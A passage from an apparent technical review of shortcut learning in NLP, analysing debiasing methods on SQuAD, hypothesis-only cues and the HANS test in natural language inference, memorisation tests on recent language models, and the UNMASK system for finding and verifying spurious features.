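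LearnedMixin's low average bias overstates how well the method works, because most of the reduction comes from answer length, where the bias fell from 12.5 to 0.9. People have a gap of 13.6 on that feature, so the model's original gap was no larger than the human one. The gap closed mainly because the model lost about 10 points of accuracy on short answers, while accuracy on long answers rose by only 1.4 points. On each of the other five features, LearnedMixin lowered accuracy on the worse subset. Without answer length, resampling has the lowest average bias.

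### Why the two measures came apart

Word distance is the clearest case. Confidence regularization raised F1 on the other datasets by an average of 2.8 points, and by 7.5 on NaturalQuestions, but it also raised prediction bias from 8.6 to 9.7. Mikula and colleagues infer that debiasing can improve out-of-distribution scores without reducing reliance on the shortcut. They suggest that question-answering datasets share biases, so a model can keep using a shortcut and still do well on new data. Their evidence is that models trained on other datasets show many of the same gaps.

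The first half of this is sound, but the explanation is less certain. Štefánik and colleagues ranked their ten models by score on each dataset and by average reliance on shortcuts, then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. TriviaQA had the highest correlation, about 0.8, and NaturalQuestions the lowest, 0.09. SQuAD's own validation set reached 0.70. With ten models, anything between about −0.5 and 0.5 could be chance, but the contrast between TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions is hard to dismiss. If shared shortcuts kept a dataset from exposing them, TriviaQA should have been among the worst at it, because training on it produces such large gaps.

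Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the format of the texts explains the poor correlation on NaturalQuestions. Its texts contain references, and those in SearchQA, where the correlation was also poor (0.25), contain markers between passages. Scores on such data may mostly reflect how well a model handles the format. This fits the 2023 results well. Nearly all of LearnedMixin's loss and most of confidence regularization's gain came from NaturalQuestions, and on AdversarialQA none of the methods changed the average by more than a quarter of a point. The two measures therefore disagree largely because of NaturalQuestions.

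Confidence regularization might also help for a reason unrelated to shortcuts, because learning from a teacher's probabilities instead of the right answers alone can itself improve a model. The paper's appendix gives the upper limit on b as 0.1 in one place and 0.9 in another. If 0.1 is correct, a 95% target would never fall below 93%, and the method would have done little more than copy the teacher. Training a model on the teacher's unaltered probabilities would have shown whether they explain the improvement, but Mikula and colleagues report no such run.

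The 1.1-point rise in the word-distance bias is weak evidence of greater reliance on word distance. It comes from one training run per model, and chance variation in the bootstrap alone could explain much of it. Accuracy on the harder subset also rose, from 70.7% to 71.6%, and the gap widened because accuracy on the easier subset rose more.

A direct test of the shared-bias explanation would split the other datasets by the same features. If the shortcuts are shared, a debiased model's gains should come mostly from items where the shortcut works. Mikula and colleagues measured gaps only on SQuAD, so their results can't show where the gains on those datasets were.

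### Removing one bias can strengthen another

After debiasing a model against one feature, Mikula and colleagues measured the bias on every feature again. Some biases fell along with the targeted one, but others rose. When LearnedMixin targeted subject position, the bias on answer length rose by 4.9 points and the bias on word distance by 3.2. Confidence regularization raised the bias on matching entities by 1.6 to 2.2 points in all five cases where it targeted another feature. On average, the bias on untargeted features rose by about 0.6 points with LearnedMixin and 0.3 with resampling, and stayed about the same with confidence regularization.

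Natural difficulty and single training runs make these changes hard to interpret. Ravichander and colleagues avoided both problems by planting the cues themselves and averaging results over five training runs. In one of their six tasks, a model judges whether two sentences mean the same, such as "What the group hate most is the sickness" and the same sentence with "illness". In some pairs, they replaced "hate" with "like" if the answer was yes and with "love" if it was no. In some, they also added an opening phrase to each sentence, which was the same in both only if the answer was yes. They then debiased BERT against the first cue alone and measured how often its predictions followed the second. A value of 0.5 means the cue had no influence, and 1 means it decided every answer.

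| Task | No debiasing | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.750 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.825 |
| Logic with "and" and "or" | 0.637 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.627 |
| Commonsense inference | 0.727 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.652 |

Reweighting gives less weight to items that can be solved using the first cue, and product of experts is the approach LearnedMixin builds on. Both almost eliminated the first cue's influence and made the model follow the second cue more often in all six tasks. Confidence regularization increased use of the second cue in only three tasks, but it also removed less of the first cue's influence. On the commonsense task, accuracy without any cues stayed near 50% with every method. BERT couldn't do the task, so it followed the second cue once the first was gone. A newer model, DeBERTa-large, behaved in much the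 same way.

The second cue can have a stronger influence even if the model doesn't give it more weight. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows this with a simple linear model in which each cue adds a weighted vote. On some items, one shortcut points to the wrong answer and another points to the right one. Removing the helpful shortcut leaves nothing to offset the harmful one, so accuracy on those items can fall even though no other weight has changed.

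Something similar happens in the training of chat models. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained the small chat model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to get high scores from a second model that rates answers. Such scoring models tend to rate long answers higher, so the team subtracted a penalty for length from the score. Answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and got fewer TriviaQA questions right, while its score on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU didn't change. The same training without the penalty had neither side effect. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on removing biases of this kind, and none reported enough to tell whether the bias had gone or had only moved to another feature.

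## Sentence-pair inference: splitting items by whether half the input gives the answer away

The SQuAD heuristics measured whether a shortcut might help with a question, but didn't use the shortcut to answer it. In natural language inference (NLI), researchers can do that by training a simple classifier on only one of the two sentences in each input. They then run it on every test item and split the items by whether its answer was right.

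Each item in MNLI is a premise followed by a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 pairs based on photo captions. The premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. "There are at least three people on a loading dock" follows from it. "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" contradicts it. "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" could be true or false.

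### How workers' habits became cues

Online workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI and the later MNLI. Each worker got a premise and had to write one entailment, one neutral hypothesis and one contradiction. The quickest way to write a contradiction is to add "not". A worker can write a neutral hypothesis by adding a purpose, such as providing for a family, and an entailment by making a detail vaguer.

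The instructions may have encouraged this. In SNLI's example, the premise described two dogs running through a field, and the entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors." "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in the dataset. Length is also a cue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral.

Some phrases determine the label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that "nobody is" occurred only in contradictions. But each cue is fairly rare. The five words most typical of contradictions in MNLI each appear in at most 7.6% of them, so a splitting rule based on one word would miss most of the affected items.

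### Easy and hard items

Gururangan and colleagues solved this by training a classifier to find the cues:

1. Train a classifier on the hypotheses and labels of the training set, without the premises.
2. Run it on the hypotheses of the test set.
3. Call the items it gets right "easy" and the rest "hard".
4. Train an NLI model in the normal way, on both sentences, and compare its accuracy on the two subsets.

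Researchers call a model that gets only part of the input a partial-input baseline. (The multiple-choice version, which gets the answer options without the question, comes up in a later section.) Gururangan and colleagues used an off-the-shelf classifier that looks only at which words and word pairs occur. It got 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MNLI right, while always giving the most common label would have scored 34.3% and 35.4%. They then tested three of the best NLI models of the time:

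| Model | SNLI easy | SNLI hard | Gap | MNLI easy | MNLI hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 92.4% | 69.4% | 23.0 | 85.3% | 55.8% | 29.5 |
| ESIM | 92.6% | 71.3% | 21.3 | 86.2% | 59.3% | 26.9 |
| DIIN | 93.4% | 72.7% | 20.7 | 87.6% | 64.1% | 23.5 |

This is a true agreement split, because the classifier produces the shortcut's answer for every item. Gururangan and colleagues concluded from the gaps that the models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. They may well be right, but the gaps alone don't establish it, because a blunt contradiction with "nobody" in it may be easier for any reader, including one who compares it carefully with the premise. Gururangan and colleagues report no human accuracy on the two subsets, so we can't estimate natural difficulty as Mikula and colleagues did for SQuAD.

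### Changing the premise and keeping the hypothesis

A more direct test is to change the premise so that the correct label changes, and check whether the model's answer changes too. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, ran this test on 300 SNLI items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, editing the premises by hand. In one item, the premise described a girl walking an ox in a green field, and the hypothesis was that she was riding it in a desert. They changed the premise so that she was riding the ox in the Sahara, which changed the correct label from contradiction to entailment.

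A model that ignored the premise would get nearly all the edited items wrong. RoBERTa got 73% of them right, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set, so it was mostly using the premise. It was weakest on items whose label changed from neutral to entailment, getting only 42% right, possibly because cues for "neutral" outweighed the new premise.

In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the idea by pairing each hypothesis with a random premise from another item, which makes "neutral" almost always the right answer. They counted how often a model changed its answer on items it had originally labeled entailment or contradiction. Models trained on RTE, a smaller NLI dataset with weaker cues, did so at least 97% of the time. Models trained on MNLI did so between 47% and 82% of the time, so they often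 predicted entailment or contradiction for unrelated sentences.

When Elazar and colleagues added random pairs labelled "neutral" to the MNLI training data, the share of answers that T5-Large changed rose from 71.5% to 99.7%. Its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 89.3%, so ignoring the premise had not improved its score on the benchmark. Strong cues in the data didn't always lead models to ignore part of the input. In SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD with unanswerable questions, a model given only the question also scored far above the baseline, yet models given the full input changed their answers about 98% of the time.

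Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, tested models on easy and hard subsets of 561 SNLI items. RoBERTa got 98.9% of the easy items and 83.1% of the hard ones right, and GPT-4o got 96.3% and 85.6%. They then replaced every premise with "Something is happening". RoBERTa still gave the original label for 51.4% of the easy items, but for only 28.1% of the hard ones, which is below chance. So RoBERTa had learned the cues and used them when the premise was useless. This test doesn't measure how much the cues contribute when the premise is informative.

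### HANS: items where word overlap gives the wrong answer

A hypothesis-only classifier can't detect cues that involve both sentences, so the hard items may still contain some. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the items it had failed before. One had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the extra word "camera", which made "contradiction" a good guess because people smile at cameras.

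Word overlap is the best-known cue of this kind. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI predict entailment whenever all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. They counted 2,158 pairs in the MNLI training set that support this rule and only 261 that contradict it.

Because the exceptions are rare, McCoy and colleagues built a test set of their own, called HANS. They wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 items from each. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" doesn't, although it contains the same words as the first sentence. HANS also tests two narrower versions of the rule. In one, the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise: "The doctor near the actor danced" doesn't entail "The actor danced". In the other, the hypothesis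 is a complete grammatical unit within the premise: "If the artist slept, the actor ran" doesn't entail "The artist slept".

The table shows BERT's accuracy after training on MNLI, alongside results for GPT-4. The GPT-4 results come from *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which tested the model on part of HANS without worked examples.

| Hypothesis consists of | BERT, shortcut right | BERT, shortcut wrong | GPT-4, shortcut right | GPT-4, shortcut wrong |
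|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the premise | 95% | 16% | 96.7% | 100.0% |
| An unbroken run of words | 99% | 4% | 95.8% | 73.5% |
| A complete grammatical unit | 98% | 16% | 96.7% | 80.0% |

HANS has equal numbers of entailed and non-entailed items for each version of the rule, so chance accuracy is 50%. BERT scored 84% on MNLI. Ravuru and Srivastava got a similar result for BERT, with 9.5% accuracy on the non-entailed items in the first row. The next section covers their automatic search for cues such as overlap and negation.

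This is much better evidence of a shortcut than the gap between easy and hard items, because McCoy and colleagues also tested people. Online workers who passed control questions got 75% of the entailed items and 77% of the others right, so natural difficulty can't explain BERT's gap of about 80 points. BERT could also learn the task, since it got nearly everything in HANS right after training on MNLI plus 30,000 HANS-like items.

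Every item in HANS has high overlap, though, so it fills only the "cue present" row of the four-cell table. A model that tended to answer "entailment" on odd template sentences for some other reason would produce the same pattern. BERT's score on MNLI shows that it doesn't always answer "entailment", but MNLI's sentences look quite different from those in HANS.

Yuan and colleagues tested negation with a counterfactual edit, adding an irrelevant phrase such as "and green is not red" to MNLI hypotheses without changing the correct label. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. But it also fell to 67.4% when they added phrases without negation, such as "and red is red", five times. A good part of the drop may come from the strange wording rather than the negation.

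### Memorisation as a rival explanation

Large language models are trained on much of the web, which may include the benchmarks. A model that does well on damaged MNLI items might be using a cue that survived the damage or might have memorised the original items. Elazar and colleagues suspected memorisation in GPT-3 because, with more worked examples, it became more accurate on MNLI but less likely to react to a random premise.

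In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared the two explanations on eight language models. Four have downloadable weights (Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3), and four run on other companies' servers (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7). They deleted or shuffled words and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept:

share kept = (accuracy on damaged items − chance) / (accuracy on intact items − chance)

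A RoBERTa model trained for comparison scored 87.8% on intact MNLI and 72.8% without nouns. Chance is 33.3%, so the model kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy (39.5 of 54.5 points).

With nouns removed, every system that answered directly kept 36–72% on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers had to write hypotheses that strong models misclassified. Grok 4.7, the only system that reasons before answering, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI.

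If memorisation explained this, models should do better on damaged items whose text was in their training data. OLMo's developers publish their data, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search an earlier version of the data for 13-word sequences from the benchmarks. They found 21% of MNLI's premises and 72% of those in the first part of ANLI, the opposite of the pattern expected from memorisation. They also compared losses on found and unfound items for the four downloadable models. Of 80 comparisons, 7 had confidence intervals that excluded zero, some above and some below, while about 4 would be expected by chance. The search would have missed reworded copies, and it doesn't reveal what the other companies' models trained on.

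Background knowledge can also make up for missing text, so doing well on items with text removed is not in itself a sign of a shortcut. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all the evidence passages from BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions, and the models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance. A classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the models' performance probably came from knowledge of biology rather than cues in the questions.

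### How much easy and hard items lose

To test the shortcut explanation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis split MNLI into easy items, which a hypothesis-only classifier got right (54.3% of the total), and hard items, which it got wrong. If models use the cues this classifier found, a change to the data that keeps those cues should reduce accuracy less on easy items than on hard ones, and this advantage should disappear when the change removes the cues.

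The two OLMo models fit this well. The table shows how many percentage points less the easy items lost:

| Model | Nouns deleted | Words shuffled | Premise deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 7.5 | 10.2 | 18.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.0 | 6.7 | 17.0 |

Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern, with a smaller difference of 2.0 points when nouns were removed. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes "not", "no" and "never", the result reversed, and easy items lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more than hard ones in all three models.

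These differences are stronger evidence than a plain accuracy gap. On intact input, OLMo 3 32B got 93.6% of the easy items and 87.4% of the hard ones right, and natural difficulty could explain the whole 6.2-point gap. Comparing accuracy losses measures each subset against its own starting score, so a constant difference in difficulty cancels out.

The higher starting score of the easy items still matters because it gives them more accuracy to lose. OLMo 3 32B kept 70% of its above-chance accuracy without nouns. If both subsets had lost the same 30%, easy items would have lost 0.30 × 6.2 = 1.9 points more than hard ones, but they lost 7.5 points less. With only nouns and verbs left, the model kept 38%, so by the same calculation easy items would have lost 0.62 × 6.2 = 3.8 points more, which is within the range that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found. The reversal on MNLI therefore looks like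 the easy items losing their advantage, as the shortcut explanation predicts, without becoming harder than the rest.

But negation words carry meaning as well as being cues. A careful reader can still see that "The dog is running" and "The dog is not running" contradict each other when the nouns are removed, but not when "not" is removed. A model that reads both sentences properly would therefore show some of the same pattern. This objection doesn't apply when the premise is missing, because the model has nothing to compare the hypothesis with. The result without a premise is much like RoBERTa's with "Something is happening", and shows what a model relies on when it can't compare the two sentences.

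The other five models didn't show a consistent effect on MNLI:

- Muse Glimmer 30B showed it only when verbs were missing or the words were in random order.
- GPT-4o went the other way without nouns, with easy items losing 9.2 points more, and showed no reliable difference otherwise.
- DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed it only without the premise (7.9 points).
- Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 didn't show it at all.

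The tests of the hosted models were less sensitive. They used 2,000 MNLI items, or 400 for Grok. Damaged input also pushes many models towards a single answer. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label for 87% of the items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this where they could by subtracting each label's average score before picking the highest, but Mistral and Grok don't return scores. The two researchers don't settle why the effect was missing, and can't rule out that the hosted models memorised MNLI.

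The split is also rough because it depends on one weak classifier. Suppose the classifier has a usable cue for a share k of the items and guesses at random among the three labels on the rest. Then k + (1 − k)/3 = 0.543, so k is about 31%, and the other 23 points of its 54.3% accuracy come from lucky guesses. By this estimate, around two fifths of the "easy" items have no cue that the classifier can use. Some hard items will have cues that it missed, so the real effect of the cues is probably larger than the measured one.

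Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, used a stronger hypothesis-only model, based on RoBERTa, to identify the hardest fifth or so of MNLI. RoBERTa-Large scored 90.4% on the full validation set and 79.7% on the hard items. When they removed the hard items from the training data, accuracy on the hard validation items fell to 68.2%. Removing the same number of random items made no difference. Models evidently learn from the exceptions to a cue, and rely more on the cue when those exceptions are missing from the training data.

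### New items in two styles

The premises of the 368 new items come from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. For each premise, two language models that were not being tested, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote hypotheses in two styles. In the final set, 168 items follow MNLI's instructions and examples, and 148 follow instructions that rule out the best-known cues. The other 52 pair old and new versions of sentences in Wikipedia articles. Negation words appear in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-avoiding ones. The MNLI classifier got 65.5% of the MNLI-style items right and 41.9% of the cue-avoiding items.

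The first four numeric columns show the share of above-chance accuracy each model kept. The last column shows how many more points the hard items lost than the easy ones when nouns were missing, within the MNLI-style group.

| Model | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Nouns and verbs only, MNLI style | Nouns and verbs only, cue-free | Advantage of easy items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% | 16.0 |
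| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% | 10.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% | 17.8 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% | 18.5 |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% | 17.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% | 28.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50% | 42% | not tested | not tested | 22.7 |

The five models that had shown no consistent effect on MNLI also show an advantage for the MNLI-style items when nouns are removed. When only nouns and verbs are left, the advantage reverses in four of them, and there are no figures for the fifth, Grok 4.7. Memorisation can't explain either result. A higher starting score doesn't explain the reversal here, because these figures are shares of each group's own starting accuracy. The point about "not" carrying meaning applies more strongly than on MNLI, because only one of the two groups has negation in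 its contradictions.

Only about 58 of the MNLI-style items are hard, so the margin of error on the last column is probably more than 10 points. For OLMo 3 32B, the confidence interval includes zero. The agreement across models is stronger evidence than any single row, but all the models answered the same items, so a quirk of those items would affect every row.

Most of the items also had only one annotator, and none of the 14 volunteers was a native English speaker. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept an item only if every label it received matched the intended one and nobody had flagged a problem. This removes many bad items, but one with a single annotator could still pass if that person carelessly agreed with the intended label. Annotators agreed well on the items that several people labelled, but there were only 32 of these.

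The two styles differ in more than the known cues. The cue-free hypotheses are longer, for example, and may have cues of their own. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on NLI data written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's data did much better on other models' data than on SNLI, which suggests that different language models produce similar patterns in their writing, much as the crowd workers did.

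All eight models scored between 93% and 98% on intact cue-free items, so they can make these inferences without "not" or the other familiar cues. However, their answers on damaged items seem to depend on those cues.

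## Text classifiers: shortcut rules proposed by a language model and checked by editing

A hypothesis-only classifier can sort NLI items into easy and hard ones, but it doesn't show which cues make an item easy. Researchers found cues such as negation and word overlap by studying the data and thinking about how workers wrote it. In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava released UNMASK, a system that automates this search. A language model proposes cues, a statistical test checks which of them correlate with a label, and edits to the text test whether a trained classifier uses them.

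Earlier work had already automated the search for shortcuts. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, looked for words that strongly influenced a sentiment classifier on one set of reviews but not on another. They then swapped each word for synonyms to see whether the classifier's answers changed. Because they worked mostly with single words, their method could not easily find cues such as two sentences sharing most of their words.

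### Candidate rules written as code

Ravuru and Srivastava drew 5,000 pairs from MNLI, balanced across the three labels, and gave them to GPT-4o in batches of 40 without the labels. For each batch, GPT-4o could propose up to five surface patterns, each written as a line of Python that returns true or false for any pair. A line might check, for instance, whether the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise. Each line can therefore be used to split the whole dataset.

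This produced 625 candidates, many of them faulty or redundant. Three steps reduced the number:

1. Merge rules with nearly identical descriptions, which left 395.
2. Have a second language model, Qwen3-32B, compare each rule's output with its description, and have GPT-4o rewrite the faulty ones. This left 301.
3. Merge rules that are similar and also return true for mostly the same items, which left 172.

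The repairs weren't perfect. One surviving rule is described as "contradictory absolutes" in the premise and hypothesis, but its code returns true when exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere".

The prompt gives word overlap and length ratios as examples of what a rule may measure, and GPT-4o's training data probably included papers about MNLI's cues. Its proposals of overlap, negation and length are therefore weak evidence that it could find an unknown cue in a new dataset. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that some shortcuts, such as those based on topic or writing style, can't be written as rules of this kind.

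### Odds ratio, precision and coverage

In the next stage, which uses the labels, Ravuru and Srivastava made a four-cell table for every rule and label, counting the examples with and without the cue and with and without the label. The table below shows these counts for negation words in the hypothesis and the label "contradiction". They are calculated from the published rates, scaled to 3,000 pairs with 1,000 of each label.

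| | Contradiction | Other label |
|---|---|---|
| Negation word present | 316 | 279 |
| Negation word absent | 684 | 1,721 |

- **Coverage** is the share of contradictions that have the cue: 316 / 1,000 = 31.6%.
- **Precision** is the share of pairs with the cue that are contradictions: 316 / 595 = 53%.
- **The odds ratio** is the odds of a contradiction with the cue (316 / 279 = 1.13) divided by the odds without it (684 / 1,721 = 0.40), which is about 2.85.

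The paper's introduction gives an odds ratio of 2.86 for the word "never" alone, but in the results this figure is for a rule that checks for 21 words, including "not" and "don't".

A high odds ratio doesn't always mean high precision. When a pair shares more than two words, the odds ratio for entailment is 3.49, but the precision is only 39%, compared with 33% for a random pair. About three quarters of all pairs have this cue, so it does little to identify entailments. The odds ratio is high because only about 16% of the pairs without the cue are entailments.

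With 172 rules and three labels, there were 516 links to test. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of seeing a link at least as strong as the one observed if the cue and the label were unrelated. At the usual cutoff of 5%, up to 26 of 516 unrelated links would pass by chance. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which tightened the cutoff to about 0.4% so that false discoveries should make up no more than 5% of the accepted links. They also required each link to have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and to replicate on the 30% of the data they had set aside. The search for thresholds on SQuAD was not replicated on fresh items.

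They then ranked the surviving rules by a score that gives equal weight to coverage, precision and the logarithm of the odds ratio, and kept the top ten. Because the ranking uses the held-out data, it favours rules that did well there by chance. The top rule matches pairs with "always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. It has the highest odds ratio on the list, 10.01, with a precision of 83% and a coverage of 1%. The held-out data contain about 500 contradictions, so this rule must have matched six pairs, five of them contradictions.

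### A subset test on the exceptions

The first step that uses the trained classifier compares its predictions on two subsets, items with the cue and items without it. Both subsets include only items whose correct label is not the one the cue points to. For the negation cue, these are the pairs that aren't contradictions. If the classifier wrongly predicts "contradiction" more often when a negation word is present than when it is absent, it may be using the cue.

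In a task with only two labels, all of these items would have the same correct label, so the mix of labels couldn't distort the comparison. MNLI has three labels, so the two groups can contain different proportions of entailment and neutral pairs, which could distort the comparison.

All ten features passed this test for both BERT and RoBERTa, so the test eliminated none of them. It also can't distinguish a model's use of the cue from the natural difficulty of the examples.

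### Removing the cue from the text

To get around this, Ravuru and Srivastava used counterfactual edits, in which GPT-4o rewrote items to remove the cue while keeping the correct label. A program reran the rule to confirm that the cue was gone, and Qwen3-32B labelled the edited pair without seeing the intended label. If an edit failed, GPT-4o received feedback and tried again. The whole process, from proposing rules to editing, cost about $10 in language-model fees.

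They then measured how the edit changed the classifier's probability for the label that goes with the cue:

shift = p(label | edited item) − p(label | original item)

The formula printed in the paper uses the edited item in both terms, so it would always give zero. If BERT's probability for "contradiction" falls from 90% to 80% after the edit, the shift is −10 points. A feature counted as confirmed if the probability fell by more than 3 points on average and a paired t-test gave a p-value below 0.01.

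| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Items edited | BERT's average shift | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Over half of the shorter sentence's words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Over 40% of all different words shared | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
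| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Absolute word in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
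| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The edits confirmed nine features for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and the same features were confirmed in each of three training runs. Some of the nine reflect the same shortcut, because three of the ten rules measure word overlap, six involve negation or absolute words, and one measures length.

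Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee that a model uses a feature. That is true in general, but this row is a poor example, because the test was too small to tell whether BERT uses the feature. BERT's shift is nearly the same as for the ordinary negation cue, which passed. The main difference is that this test had 27 items instead of 421. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed, but this assumes a p-value cutoff of 0.05. At the cutoff they used, 0.01, the chance was about 13%, and raising it to 80% would take roughly 120 items.

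The evidence that RoBERTa doesn't use the three BERT-only features also varies in strength. For the cue with "no" or "none", RoBERTa's shift was close to zero (t = −0.11) on the same edited items that lowered BERT's probability by 6.8 points. For the other two, the t-values were −1.67 and −1.38, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Ravuru and Srivastava call RoBERTa "immune" to all three, which is too strong for the last two. The "no" cue passed the subset test for RoBERTa but had almost no effect when GPT-4o removed it, which makes it a fairly direct case of a subset difference without detectable reliance on the suspected words.

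### What else an edit changes

In the paper's worked example, the premise is that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. The hypothesis contradicts this with the claim that "no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o rewrote the hypothesis so that temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". The instructions forbade replacing negation words with synonyms, but the edit passed because the program's list of 21 negation words includes "can't" but not "cannot". A classifier that responds to negation in general may also respond to "cannot", and the shift would then understate its reliance on negation.

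The same edit removed four of the ten cues at once. Ravuru and Srivastava normally removed all the cues in an item together and credited the resulting shift to each of them, so they treat the shift as an upper bound on the effect of any single cue. This matters for rarer features such as the "no" or "none" cue. Every item with that cue also has the broader negation cue, so BERT's response to that feature may not depend on the words in the premise.

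Edits can also change the correct label. A human reviewer checked 50 accepted NLI edits and judged that five had changed it, usually by softening a contradiction or entailment into a neutral pair, as changing "never" to "rarely" can do. Even a perfect classifier would then lower its probability for "contradiction". If that probability fell from 100% to 0% on one item in ten, the average shift would be −10 points, larger than BERT's shift for most of the contradiction cues. The five cases were borderline, so the real effect is probably much smaller, but it makes the model seem to rely on a feature more than it does. If edits to the "no" cue had often changed the label, RoBERTa's probability should have shifted too, but it barely moved, so label changes probably don't explain BERT's drop.

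A language model may also make changes it wasn't asked to make. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, showed this with film reviews and a model that scores texts. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to change whether it began with one. GPT-4o also fixed the typos, so removing the initial vowel seemed to raise the score. They solved this by rewriting each text twice, once to change the feature and once to change it back, and comparing the two rewrites. Both versions then had clean spelling, and the apparent effect of the vowel disappeared. UNMASK compares an original text with a single rewrite, so it lacks this protection.

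### Sentiment words

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the method to SST-2 and IMDB, two sets of film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. All ten features in each set were based on evaluative words and phrases such as "terrible", "excellent" and "not enough", with an average odds ratio of about 5. Five features in SST-2 and eight in IMDB had enough items to test. The edits confirmed none of them and changed BERT's probabilities by an average of only 0.3 points in SST-2 and 0.7 points in IMDB.

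They present this as a sign that the check works, since sentiment words are what the task is about, but the result was almost guaranteed. An edit that removes "terrible" has to keep the review negative, so it must express the criticism another way, which a competent classifier will recognize. The test shows that BERT doesn't depend on those exact words.

This result can't show that BERT is free of shortcuts on reviews, because UNMASK's list contained hardly anything irrelevant to the task. Wang and colleagues did find irrelevant words, such as "Spielberg" in film reviews and the brand names "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex" in kitchen reviews. In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the classifier's answer from negative to positive. Human annotators judged 32% of the top 50 words from SST-2, and all 50 from the kitchen reviews, to be real shortcuts. UNMASK's ranking favours the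 strongest predictors of the label, which in reviews are sentiment words, so it tends to leave names like "Spielberg" off the list.

### Toxic comments

CivilComments is a dataset of online comments used to train and test classifiers that decide whether a comment is toxic. Annotators also marked whether comments mention any of eight groups, such as Muslims or women. A classifier can learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity and so flag harmless comments.

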